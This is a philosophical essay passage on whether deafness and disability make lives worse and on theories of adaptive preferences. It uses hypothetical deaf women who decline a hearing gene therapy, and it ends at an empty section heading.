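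An obvious objection is that gay people's difficulties come mainly from other people, whereas no social reform would remove the difficulties of multiple sclerosis. Barnes replies that both groups have some difficulties that other people cause and some that they don't. Two men cannot have a biological child together, for instance, and prejudice isn't the reason. This is true, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of difficulty occur in similar proportions. Her comparison works better for deafness than for many disabilities, because deafness is usually painless and much of the trouble it causes comes from other people not signing.

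The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *Complex Variation Views* for the view, held by Barnes and several other writers, that disability is good for a substantial share of people, bad for another substantial share and roughly neutral for the rest. If the shares were 40%, 40% and 20%, it would be wrong to say that disability is likely to be bad for someone, or that it is likely to be neutral, even if the average effect were zero. One reason to expect so much variation is that a disability influences what a person does all day, whom she meets and how they treat her, and these effects can be good or bad.

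This view is compatible with a weak Harm View, because someone can believe both that outcomes vary enormously and that slightly more than half of them are bad. The two sides are therefore closer than names like "bad difference" and "mere difference" suggest.

It seems most plausible that the effect of deafness on how well a life goes varies from person to person. Wallis (2019), in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, collects some of the goods that writers have found in deaf lives. Signers from different countries come to understand each other much faster than speakers of unrelated languages do. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a profoundly deaf woman who could identify a musical interval by resting her hand on the piano. Kitty O'Neill, a deaf stuntwoman who set a women's land-speed record in 1976, often said that deafness deepened her concentration.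 Presumably, most deaf people don't get benefits like O'Neill's. The philosopher Rachel Cooper, whom Wallis cites, concludes that being deaf is plausibly bad for some deaf people and not for others.

### Do fewer options make a worse life?

Probably the most common argument for the Harm View is that disability takes options away. Crawley, in *Disability, Options and Well-Being* (2020), sets it out in four steps:

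1. Losing valuable options can affect a person's prospects for well-being in good ways and bad ways.
2. Disability reduces a person's valuable options.
3. When disability is the cause, the bad effects of having fewer options are greater than the good ones.
4. So, to the extent that it reduces options, disability worsens a person's prospects.

Few people would reject the first step. One objection to the second is that disability also creates options, such as joining the Deaf community or working peacefully in a noisy room. It is also unclear how to count options. A fridge of soft drinks might hold two options, water and something sweet, or six if one counts brands. Crawley answers that hearing people can also have many of the options supposedly exclusive to deaf people. For example, they can wear noise-cancelling headphones, whereas a deaf person can't choose to hear for an afternoon.

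Barnes dismisses this kind of reasoning. When Kahane and Savulescu pointed out that a hearing person can learn to sign, she called this "ridiculously simplistic" and referred them to the literature on Deaf Gain. She has a point about people who grew up hearing, because learning to sign can't give them a Deaf childhood. But Ruth has already had one, so relatively few of her present options depend on her staying deaf, though full acceptance by other Deaf people may.

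Most opponents of the argument attack the third step instead. They say a person can reach each of life's basic goods in many ways, an idea philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Ruth can't enjoy a symphony, but she can get aesthetic pleasure from paintings and signed poetry. If she already has enough ways to reach every good, extra ones may add nothing.

Crawley thinks that many people who make this reply contradict themselves, because they also praise the special options that disability brings. If extra routes to a good are worthless to someone who already has enough, then the company of the Deaf community adds nothing for a person who could find good company elsewhere. One could try to avoid the contradiction by saying that disabled people have slightly too few options without the special ones and enough with them. But disabled people differ widely in income, location and type of disability,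 so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the special options gave all of them enough.

Crawley also argues directly that extra routes help. A person with more routes is more likely to find one that suits her tastes. Different routes also suit different moods, since someone who usually likes company may sometimes prefer a novel. People can also combine routes, which is harder for a deaf person who communicates by signing or lip-reading. She needs her eyes for conversation, so she can't easily chat while watching a film or finding her way through a busy city.

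Having more options also has drawbacks, because people spend time deliberating and later regret not choosing something else. Crawley doubts that these drawbacks are much greater for non-disabled people. Anyone choosing a career or a car soon narrows the list to a few candidates and agonises over those, and disabled people generally already have more than enough options for that.

Barnes denies that options and well-being are closely connected. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more options than his poor clerk Bob Cratchit, but readers of Dickens don't conclude that Scrooge has the better life. This example shows that options don't guarantee well-being, but Crawley never said they did. His argument needs only a weak tendency for people with more good options to do better, and a single case like Scrooge's is not evidence against that.

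A related argument is that someone with fewer ways to reach a good is less secure, because she is more exposed if she loses one of them. If Ruth's eyesight failed, she would lose her usual means of conversation, while a hearing woman who lost her sight could go on talking. Jeff McMahan goes further, arguing that if each disability were neutral by itself, all of them together should be neutral too, which nobody can believe. One can answer that a person may lose several routes to a good without much harm and still be badly off when the last one goes. That answer explains McMahan's extreme case without treating each disability as bad, but anyone who gives it must accept that every loss leaves the person with fewer alternatives.

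The disadvantage of deafness described in the options argument is real, though Crawley notes that benefits of other kinds might outweigh it. It is probably smaller for Ruth than for many people. Sound doesn't interest her, so the point about tastes is weak in her case. The point about combinations is stronger, since she might like to hear a pupil call out while she is writing on the board. But Crawley compares deaf people with people who hear normally, and Ruth might become able to detect voices but not follow them. She would then have far fewer new options than the comparison suggests.

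### The argument from causing disability

Suppose a man permanently deafens a stranger by slipping a drug into her coffee. Nearly everyone would say he has done something terrible. Several philosophers, including McMahan, Peter Singer, and Kahane and Savulescu, have used judgements like this to argue that disability is not neutral. They reason that if being deaf were no worse than hearing, making someone deaf should be as acceptable as making a deaf person hear. Since it plainly isn't, they conclude that deafness must be worse.

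Barnes agrees that the man acted wrongly but thinks there are other explanations for why. He interfered with the stranger's body without her consent. He took a risk, because she may turn out to hate being deaf. He also imposed *transition costs*, since she must now learn a new language and perhaps a new job. None of this implies that people who are already deaf have worse lives. Barnes writes that becoming disabled can be a serious harm "even if being disabled is not."

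It would be wrong to give Ruth the gene therapy secretly, for the same reasons. Whoever did it would interfere with her without her consent and risk giving her a sense she disliked, and she would have to spend months making sense of noise. The act would be wrong even if hearing people have better lives on average.

Kahane and Savulescu look for cases in which Barnes's explanations don't apply. A bystander who could easily stop an accident that will disable someone, but does nothing, hasn't interfered with anyone. If a pregnant woman takes a drug that makes her child deaf and blind, the child has no earlier life to give up, so there is no transition. Most people still think both have acted wrongly. Kahane and Savulescu also find it suspicious that Barnes needs several explanations when one would do, that disability makes lives worse.

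Barnes accepts both verdicts. She thinks a bystander should prevent serious harms when he easily can, and that becoming disabled is often a serious harm. In her 2009 paper she also argues that parents must protect their children from serious local harms, even harms that later benefits might outweigh. She doesn't expect a single explanation for both verdicts, because the cases differ in consent, stigma and how the people are related. She thinks that parents in a fully accepting society would have no duty to prevent deafness, because it need not involve pain or much suffering.

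The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the intuition that causing disability is wrong even when no other explanation is available. Barnes suspects that people have this intuition because they already believe the Harm View, in which case it can't support that view. Kahane and Savulescu answer that philosophers often test theories against intuitions. A philosopher might reject utilitarianism, for instance, because it could require torturing an innocent person. Barnes accepts this in general but thinks disability is a special case, because majorities have often been confidently wrong about the well-being of minorities, as they were about gay people in the 1950s, and have done great damage as a result. Andric and Wundisch argue in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* (2015) that Barnes fails to defeat the objection.

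The argument gives some support to a weak Harm View, because Barnes's several explanations look more strained than her opponents' single one. But it is little help in judging how large the harm is, and even less in judging refusals, since Ruth isn't making anyone deaf by declining surgery.

### How disabled people rate their own lives

One can ask disabled people how their lives are going instead of relying on intuitions. For a study published in 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and about 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The result surprised many readers who had assumed such lives must be miserable. Researchers call this gap between what disabled people report and what outsiders expect the *disability paradox*.

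Other studies have found the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most disabled people rate their quality of life as high, and much higher than non-disabled people guess. Barnes, citing a review by George Loewenstein and David Schkade, says that non-disabled people are strikingly bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. Some philosophers discount the high ratings as a product of lowered expectations, but they would need evidence for that beyond the ratings. If Ruth's assistant has formed its view of deaf lives from what hearing people imagine, it will probably underestimate her quality of life.

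Some scholars have gone further and said that disabled people are about as happy as everyone else. Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, checked this against the research and found it probably false. He found ten studies from wealthy Western countries since 2000, and a few earlier ones, that compared disabled and non-disabled people in general. He also traced some famous claims back to their sources.

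One of these claims is that people paralysed in accidents soon return to their old level of happiness. The 1978 study usually cited for it, by Philip Brickman and colleagues, did not find this. The researchers asked 29 people with spinal cord injuries to rate their general happiness on a scale with a maximum of 5. The average was 2.96 about a year after the injury, compared with the 4.41 that the same people remembered from before it. The drop was large, but smaller than the researchers had expected.

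Larger studies mostly also find lower satisfaction among disabled people. In a 1990 American survey, disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied with their lives, although over two-thirds of them were satisfied. The satisfied share fell from 86% among people with slight disabilities to 49% among those with very severe ones. Richard Lucas (2007) used a German survey that followed the same people every year, so he could compare their ratings before and after they became disabled. Satisfaction changed very little after a mild disability, but it fell substantially after a moderate or severe one and stayed lower for the five years he studied. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez used data from the same survey and found no significant long-term difference, the only researcher in Hiller's review to do so.

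Hiller concludes that disabled people in rich countries typically have good lives that are, on average, somewhat less good than other people's. Describing their lives as typically good is a little generous for the most severe disabilities. In one of the studies he cites, people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years rated their satisfaction at 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

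He also argues that ableism can't explain the whole difference, and that the Mere Difference View is therefore probably false. After Lucas adjusted for employment and income, disabled people were still half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) below their own earlier ratings. Multiple sclerosis can ruin a person's sleep, which no anti-discrimination law will fix. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Adjusting for income doesn't account for rude strangers or inaccessible stations, and Hiller acknowledges that no large study has properly separated ableism from the other causes. In a later summary, *How Disability Affects Well Being*, Hiller (2025) says his findings give some support to both sides.

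There is much less evidence about people like Ruth. Only 13% of the disabled people in the 1990 survey had sensory disabilities, a category that covers more than deafness. Wallis's case for the goods of deaf life relies on argument and personal testimony, which can show that a deaf life may go very well but not how often it does.

There is slightly more evidence about people disabled from birth, and it is encouraging. In a 1992 study, people disabled from birth reported an average life satisfaction of 5.30, compared with 4.97 for people who became disabled later. Hiller notes that smaller studies of particular conditions tend to find a much bigger advantage. A plausible explanation is that someone like Ruth never had to adjust to a loss, such as by giving up a career or learning a new way to talk to her husband. But the large surveys either mix the two groups or leave out people disabled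 from birth, so nobody can infer Ruth's prospects from the main results.

### What an average can tell Ruth

Suppose researchers found that deaf people rate their lives, on average, half a standard deviation lower than hearing people do. If both groups' ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 31% of deaf people would still rate their lives above the hearing average. Ruth could easily be one of them. Even then, she might have been happier if she had been born hearing, and her own rating can't rule that out.

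Barnes argues that group averages can't be used to predict any individual's prospects, because they record what happened to other people. The philosophers Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo similarly argue that lives vary too much for any generalisation about the effects of disability to be true. Hiller replies that by this standard nobody could generalise about smoking and cancer, since some smokers never get cancer. Barnes also seems to go too far, because if the assistant knew only that Ruth was disabled, the average would be a sensible place to start. But it knows that she has been deaf from birth, is in no pain, signs fluently, and has a husband and a job that suit her. Each of these facts makes her less typical of the people surveyed, many of whom became ill or injured as adults.

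A more basic problem with using the average to judge Ruth's refusal is that the surveys compare disabled people with people who aren't disabled, or with themselves before they became disabled. The therapy could at most let her begin to hear at 34, with no childhood memory of speech and a social life built around signing. Losing a disability can be as disruptive as acquiring one, and a survey of people who grew up hearing can't show how she would cope.

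The average is still useful for correcting mistakes. If Ruth told her assistant that research had proved disability never affects anyone's happiness, it should tell her that this is wrong. If she asked whether she in particular would be happier hearing, it should say that it can't tell from the surveys.

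## What makes a preference adaptive

Ruth says that sound doesn't interest her. For most of her life no treatment could have given her natural hearing, so a sceptic might suspect that she has talked herself out of wanting something she couldn't have. Her indifference would then be an adaptive preference, and many philosophers give such preferences less weight. But fitting our wishes to our circumstances often does us good. As Begon points out in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), every preference is adaptive in a loose sense, because everyone takes some account of what they can expect to get. It is difficult to say which adjustments make a preference unreliable.

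### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach, so he declares them too green. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, based the best-known account of adaptive preferences on this story, first in a 1982 essay and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He challenged utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, and it seems odd to justify his exclusion by an opinion that the exclusion caused. The preface to a later edition of the book adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians couldn't choose between policies.

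For Elster, an adaptive preference comes from a causal process that works "behind the back" of the person. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The person comes to think less of the option without deciding to stop wanting it. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which someone recognises her limits and deliberately reshapes her aims to suit them, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do.

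Elster suggests that sour grapes and character planning have different effects. People with sour grapes usually run down what they can't have, often more than necessary, while a planner is more likely to build up her enthusiasm for what she can have. Mongin (1991), in a critical study of Elster's work, notes that this idea still lacks a test and that real cases often mix the two processes. A soldier may ask to go to the front to become braver, which is character planning, but the fighting may also harden him in ways he never intended.

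Elster also offers a check that doesn't require looking into anyone's mind. If a woman wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped her want. This freedom rules out only adaptation, since advertising or spite might still have produced the want. A lack of alternatives also doesn't prove that a want is adaptive, since a prisoner whose canteen serves only tea may have loved tea all his life.

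Mongin also criticizes two formal criteria that Elster sets out. Under the first, we presume that a person's wishes are her own if she still ranks something she can't have above the best thing she can have, because she evidently hasn't limited her wishes to her options. Under the second, a change in her options shouldn't make her reverse her ranking of any two things. Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution meets the first criterion but violates the second. Once people could picture a fairer industrial society, they thought less of the one they had and reversed their ranking of it against preindustrial life. Elster regards this as a gain in autonomy. He had proposed the second criterion only tentatively, so dropping it seems the obvious fix.

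### What is wrong with the fox's change of mind

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that the fox's new preference isn't autonomous, but argues that Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing desires shaped by irrational processes. That account can't explain why sour grapes counts as an irrational process.

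It is also hard to say how the fox differs from a Stoic. Having a cause doesn't set the fox's preference apart, because deliberate planning has causes too. Being formed unconsciously isn't enough to make a preference adaptive either, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire for food or sleep. Elster also says that planners reshape their desires in the light of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wishes she had no disobedient desires. If she suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes, she follows her meta-preference but hardly seems more autonomous. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to having few other ways to live.

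Colburn proposes that a preference fails to be autonomous when its explanation is *covert*, meaning that it could not be the right explanation if the person knew about it. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They think they want it because it's delicious. If they learned about the frames, they would either find another reason for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on rejecting the grapes for their sourness once he realises that he thinks them sour because they are too high. A desire for sleep, by contrast, survives a full explanation of its origin.

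This is a clear improvement on Elster, and it suggests that an adviser could tell the person the suspected explanation and see what happens to the preference. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), offers a different repair, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't. The fox still likes sweet fruit in general, so his contempt for these particular grapes doesn't fit with the rest of what he thinks. But a fox who went on to despise all sweet fruit would be coherent again, even though he would have deceived himself more thoroughly.

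Other definitions leave the psychology out. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, considers a person who loses the best option in a set. Her preferences adapt if the loss makes her rank the best remaining option strictly above the one she lost. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, after which he prefers farming.

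Bob's case is a problem for theorists who measure freedom by counting how many of a person's favourite options are open to him. By his original preferences, Bob lost freedom when the ban closed off medicine, his only favourite. But he now prefers farming, which was always open to him, so by his new preferences he seems to have lost no freedom. A Stoic might say that Bob really has freed himself. Costella agrees with most writers on the subject that this reply can hide oppression. She argues that a measure of freedom can avoid the problem by taking account of how options let people express themselves through their choices.

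Costella's definition doesn't depend on whether Bob changed his mind deliberately. That makes it a poor test of whether his thinking is flawed, but it highlights that even someone who adapts consciously and sensibly may stop reporting a real loss, a problem that Elster's contrast can obscure.

### People who come to accept deprivation

The fox wanted the grapes until he found he couldn't reach them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have learned over a lifetime to expect very little. Begon recounts Sen's best-known evidence, the answers that widows and widowers in India gave about their health in 1944, after the Bengal famine. The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness, yet only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of the widowers.

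A government that handed out medical care according to complaints would have sent most of it to the men. Sen concluded that people's satisfaction is a bad measure of what they need, because it reflects their expectations as well as their condition. He proposed looking instead at *capabilities*, the things a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished. His argument doesn't depend on why the widows answered as they did. They may have deceived themselves or had little idea of what good health feels like.

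Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach with Sen, gives the example of Jayamma in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and promoted only men. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain.

Nussbaum thinks Elster was wrong to concentrate on how a preference forms. A child who dreams of becoming the world's best opera singer usually drops the idea without ever deciding to, and is often better off for it. Nussbaum also describes videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women their options. If the videos had persuaded women to hide in the house all day, nobody would call the result progress, however much the women had learned. So people who approve of the videos must already believe that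 self-respect and earning a living are good.

Nussbaum makes that belief explicit with a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and emotional attachments. If someone prefers life without an item on the list out of habit, that preference doesn't count when deciding what a society should secure for its members, though an equally habitual preference for having the item does. So Jayamma's acceptance of unequal treatment is no reason to continue it.

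Nussbaum's list covers opportunities, which people are free not to use. Begon mentions a celibate monk who sees the value of being able to have a sexual relationship but chooses not to have one. He isn't rejecting a capability, so Nussbaum's rule doesn't apply to his preference.

One worry is that the method goes round in a circle. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on the list, but if only people who value the items on it count as reliable, then agreement is guaranteed. Nussbaum can reply that the moral argument for the list comes first and that agreement only confirms it. This breaks the circle, though it leaves dissenters with little chance of changing the list. Begon prefers to require that people have *had* an opportunity before their rejection of it counts, whether or not they value it. That seems fairer, because someone who has tried paid work and disliked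 it knows something that Jayamma's employer doesn't. (Barnes has a further objection, that Nussbaum's list would dismiss the views of contented disabled people.)

### What the person would choose under better conditions

The philosopher Serene Khader considers both the content of a preference and its history. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. In a 2012 article, she describes the bad conditions as oppression, and counts a preference as a product of oppression if, for example, it would disappear once the person had better conditions or knew more of the facts.

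Each condition excludes some preferences that a cruder account would count as adaptive. The first excludes a poor woman's taste in music, so nobody needs to investigate it. The second excludes the preference of someone who grew up with every advantage and later took a vow of poverty. The third excludes the preference of someone who grew up poor but would choose a hard life even if they hadn't.

The third condition needs some defence, though. If a preference is bad because it prevents someone from flourishing, it isn't obvious why her willingness to keep it under better conditions should excuse it. The natural answer is that such a preference is really hers, so other people should respect it. This is a good answer, but it makes autonomy important in its own right, alongside flourishing.

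Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2015) centres its account of adaptive preferences on autonomy. On this account, a preference is not adaptive if the person has kept it after reflecting on it while she had valuable alternatives that she could realistically imagine taking up. Only the alternatives have to be valuable, so a person can turn down several good options for a worthless one without her preference counting as adaptive.

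Khader asks what a person would prefer if she had better options, while Terlazzo asks what she has actually preferred when she had them. They would disagree about a woman who has never had a decent alternative but would have turned one down. Khader's question doesn't count her lack of opportunity against her, but Terlazzo's is easier to answer with confidence because it doesn't require guessing about a life she never led. Often the best way to answer Khader's question is to improve the woman's conditions, which is usually worth doing anyway, and see what she does.

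Terlazzo needs the requirement that alternatives be valuable, because without it a labourer who compared two brutal employers and picked one would count as having chosen freely among alternatives. One might object that an outsider shouldn't decide which alternatives are valuable. If a person had several options she thought worth considering, it seems presumptuous to say that her preference isn't her own because someone else thought them all worthless. Terlazzo can keep the requirement modest by setting a low bar for value.

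### Three cases compared

The differences between these accounts are easier to see when each is applied to the same three cases. The first two are the fox, treated as a person, and Jayamma. The third is an invented climber who loses a leg in an accident and has other injuries that rule out climbing again. He gets about well on a good artificial leg. After thinking about what he could still do and enjoy, he takes up the cello, and a few years later he says he would rather play than climb.

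| Account | The fox | Jayamma | The climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Adaptive | Adaptive only if a hidden process removed or prevented a wish for better treatment | Not adaptive, because he planned the change |
| Sen | Not the kind of case he had in mind | Her acceptance doesn't show that she has what she needs | His contentment doesn't show that he needs no help getting about |
| Nussbaum | Not adaptive, because grapes aren't a central capability | Adaptive | Not adaptive, if he still values the opportunity to move about |
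| Khader | Not adaptive, unless he is starving | Adaptive, if she would want more under better conditions | Not adaptive, because music is compatible with flourishing |
| Terlazzo | Probably adaptive, because he never considered the grapes as a live option | Adaptive until she has had valuable alternatives | Not adaptive, if he had other good pursuits to choose from |

The fox is Elster's model case, but he barely interests writers who judge preferences by their content, because missing a bunch of grapes is no great deprivation. La Fontaine's fox, though, is nearly dying of hunger. If the grapes are the only food around, his contempt for them is inconsistent with basic flourishing, scarcity produced it, and he would drop it if the vine were lower. He therefore has an adaptive preference on Khader's earlier wording, but not on her later one, because the height of the vine isn't a form of oppression.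 Khader wants to know which preferences deserve public concern, and a well-fed fox doesn't need help. That would explain why, on the earlier wording, the same self-deception counts only when the fox is starving, which otherwise seems a little strange.

The positions reverse in Jayamma's case. She may understand that she doesn't ask for promotion because the kiln never promotes women. If so, the influence on her preference isn't covert, and Elster and Colburn would find no fault in how she formed it. One could complain that they have missed what is wrong, but they don't have to say that the kiln treats her well, because its wages are unfair whether or not anything is wrong with her preferences.

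Suppose the kiln then offers Jayamma a skilled job, with training and better pay. She thinks it over and decides to keep carrying bricks because her friends do. Khader and Terlazzo would now have good reason to accept her preference as her own. Nussbaum could accept her decision not to use the opportunity, but would not let the kiln cite it as a reason to withdraw the offer from other women.

None of the five accounts picks out the climber's love of music, although Costella's bare definition does, because the climber lost his favourite pursuit and now ranks another above it. His case shows how little follows from the fact that someone has adapted. Terlazzo's verdict also depends on how one describes his preference. He has chosen the cello over many other activities, but since the accident he has never had to choose it over climbing. If her test required the lost option to be available, nobody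 with a permanent injury could pass it, which is a good reason to read it as requiring only some valuable alternatives.

If the climber had never planned anything, but had drifted into music and begun to say, without noticing why, that climbing had always been a sport for fools, Elster would again disagree with Nussbaum and Khader. Elster would now call the preference adaptive, while they would still see a man with a good life. It seems that he is wrong about climbing and that his music is as worthwhile as before.

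### A person's good and what others owe her

Some of the disagreement about Jayamma comes from asking two questions at once. In another 2015 paper, Terlazzo divides accounts of adaptive preferences into those about well-being and those meant to help reduce oppression. Begon divides the preferences themselves in a similar way. A *well-being adaptive* preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, and she probably formed it irrationally. A *justice adaptive* preference is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, and the person who has it may be entirely rational.

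A preference can be adaptive in either sense, both or neither. A kidnap victim who has become attached to her captor and doesn't want to leave has a preference that is adaptive in both senses. She would be better off wanting her freedom and getting it, and she is entitled to it. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he isn't entitled to grapes. Begon classes the preferences of some of Sen's widows as adaptive only in the other sense, which concerns what people are entitled to. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may need them to look after her later. Her preference could be a sensible guide to her interests in a terrible situation, as Khader has also argued. But it gives a government no reason to treat her health as less important than a widower's.

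The distinction allows someone to discount a preference for one purpose without calling the person who holds it confused, which is valuable when those people are used to being dismissed. It doesn't help a utilitarian who thinks that people are entitled to whatever best serves their interests. That view leaves only one question to ask, and Begon accepts that the two categories then become one.

Her test for well-being adaptation is less clear than it looks. It asks whether the person would be better off if she both gave up the preference and got what she then wanted. By that standard the widows' preferences are a poor guide after all, because they would be better off wanting enough food and having it. Begon avoids this result by judging their preferences within the circumstances they were stuck in. Jayamma's case shows why circumstances matter. While the kiln promotes only men, wanting a promotion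 would mostly make her miserable. Once the kiln changes its rules, the same resignation could keep her from a better job. A new option can therefore make a preference a bad guide to someone's good even if she hasn't changed.

Begon calls a preference justice adaptive when a person formed it without some minimum level of the central capabilities. Two women may both want to live with almost no possessions. If one entered a religious order after considering other lives, and the other grew up in a society that never let women own much, only the second woman's preference is justice adaptive. The minimum also changes over time. A sixteenth-century villager and one of Sen's widows might have been equally ill and resigned, but only the widow lacked medical care that people of her time could reasonably expect.

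Begon applies this to deafness. She suggests that a deaf person's preference for a life without music might be well-being adaptive if they don't know why they have it and would be better off having tried the alternative. But it isn't justice adaptive, because a decent life doesn't require music. Many deaf people would dislike her conclusion that a society would no longer owe them a cure if it removed every barrier to their education, work and participation. She allows that in practice a government may have to provide implants because it can't remove all those barriers.

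Ruth's refusal helps answer at most one of Begon's two questions. It may be good evidence about what suits her, but a health service can't use it to decide whether to offer the therapy to other deaf adults.

### Does adaptation itself matter?

So far, "preference" has covered several different things. Engel separates adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values, and the familiar examples include all four. The fox has come to believe that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct that belief. Sen's widows reported a belief about their health, which a medical examination might have changed. If Jayamma would love a promotion but doesn't ask because she thinks it's pointless, only her choice has adapted, and the remedy is to change the kiln's rules. The climber has a new desire, which needs no remedy. Friedman's obedient wife values obedience, and that value is harder to change because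 she may judge any alternative by it.

An adviser who only calls a preference adaptive hasn't said which of these she means, so she hasn't shown what might be done about it. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that if the usual examples are problematic, their being adaptive can't be the reason. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

Two cases make this plausible. In the first, Jayamma's neighbour at the kiln also accepts lower pay, but because she has always believed, on her father's word, that women deserve less. She would have believed this however many jobs were open to her, so she hasn't adapted to a lack of options. Yet if Jayamma's preference is troubling because it leaves her poor, or because she has never seriously considered anything else, her neighbour's is troubling for the same reason. In the second case, the climber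 has adapted, and nothing is wrong with his preference. Across all three people, the presence or absence of poverty, ignorance or self-deception explains whether the preference is troubling, and adaptation seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Eftekhari replies to Dorsey in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) that some adaptive preferences involve a peculiar error of reasoning, in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox might be doing this if he stretched the word "sour" to cover grapes he would once have called ripe. This may well be a real mistake, and a lack of options may often cause it. But Dorsey can accept both points and say that the error itself makes the preference irrational, since someone who made the same error out of snobbery would be just as irrational.

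Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. Bruckner too separates good preferences from bad by the person's own appraisal of them, whatever their history. This gives the right answer for the climber, who can look back at how he came to the cello and be glad of it. It is less convincing for Friedman's obedient wife, who might approve of her obedience precisely because her upbringing worked so well.

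Dorsey's conclusion therefore looks right, at least as a claim about what makes a preference bad. Adaptation can still be a useful clue that a preference is bad. If a witness has a motive to lie, a detective should check her story more carefully, but the motive doesn't make the story false. Similarly, if someone stopped wanting a thing soon after losing it, that is a reason to ask whether she has a false belief about it or has ever had a decent alternative.

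## Telling a refusal based on values from one based on a lack of options

A second hypothetical woman, Paula, is also 34 and deaf from birth, and her OTOF variants make her eligible for the same free therapy as Ruth. Paula works in a hotel laundry that gives no paid leave, so she would lose about three weeks' wages if she had the treatment. Her teachers discouraged signing, and every spring a surgeon visited the school to tell the pupils how much they would gain from implants. Two of her friends had the operation and don't remember anyone asking whether they wanted it. She has also seen a video claiming that the new therapy leaves a third of patients permanently unable to walk straight. This is false, although dizziness is a common side effect.

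Paula and Ruth both decline, and both say they don't want to hear. Ruth's refusal seems to express what she cares about, while Paula's seems to have more to do with her wages, her school and a video. An adviser needs a way to tell such refusals apart without relying on whether he likes the decision.

### Dismissing both women at once

One shortcut is to discount what both women say. The argument is that deafness takes away options, and people with few options often come to prefer what they have. Deaf people would therefore say they were content whether or not deafness was bad for them, so their contentment is no evidence that it isn't. Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that this argument appeals to non-disabled people because it lets them go on believing that disability is a tragedy, however many disabled people tell them otherwise.

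Elizabeth Barnes objected to the argument in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and again in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). Her target is the kind of account that Nussbaum gives, on which an adaptive preference must be for something bad or second-rate. Lim, in *Review of Elizabeth Barnes’ The Minority Body*, sets out her reasoning, which applies to deafness as follows:

1. A preference is adaptive if someone formed it in response to restricted options and it is for something that people should not, other things being equal, prefer.
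2. Restricted options aren't enough by themselves. Men can't give birth, which is a severe and permanent restriction, but nobody dismisses a man who says he is happy to be male.
3. So anyone who calls a preference for being deaf adaptive must also hold that being deaf is worse than hearing.
4. Whether it is worse is the very thing in dispute, and Deaf people's testimony was meant to be evidence about it.
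5. So nobody can use the label to dismiss that testimony without first showing, on other grounds, that deafness is bad.

In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) argues that Barnes overstates what this achieves. A sceptic who believes that deafness is bad for people and being male isn't can apply the label to one group and not the other. She may be unable to persuade a Deaf person, but people can reasonably believe things they can't prove to an opponent. This seems correct, but it concedes most of what Barnes needs. Since the label only explains why Deaf people disagree with her, the sceptic needs some other reason to believe that deafness is bad, such as the argument from lost options.

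Barnes's objection doesn't apply to accounts like Elster's or Colburn's, which define adaptive preferences by how they formed, not by whether their objects are bad. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that those accounts don't support a general dismissal either. He considers the two most common approaches, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, and concludes that both rule out blanket claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's views of their own lives. Such claims fail on the first approach because a preference's autonomy depends on how a particular person came to have it, and Ruth and Paula have very different histories despite sharing a diagnosis. They fail on the second because what a person's life contains, which also varies a great deal, determines whether a preference is bad for her.

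Stramondo directs this conclusion at disability bioethicists as well as mainstream ones. A doctor who says that every contented Deaf person is in denial hasn't looked at how any particular person came to want what she wants. The same is true of an activist who says that every deaf person who longs to hear has absorbed hearing people's prejudices.

### What a person's word can show

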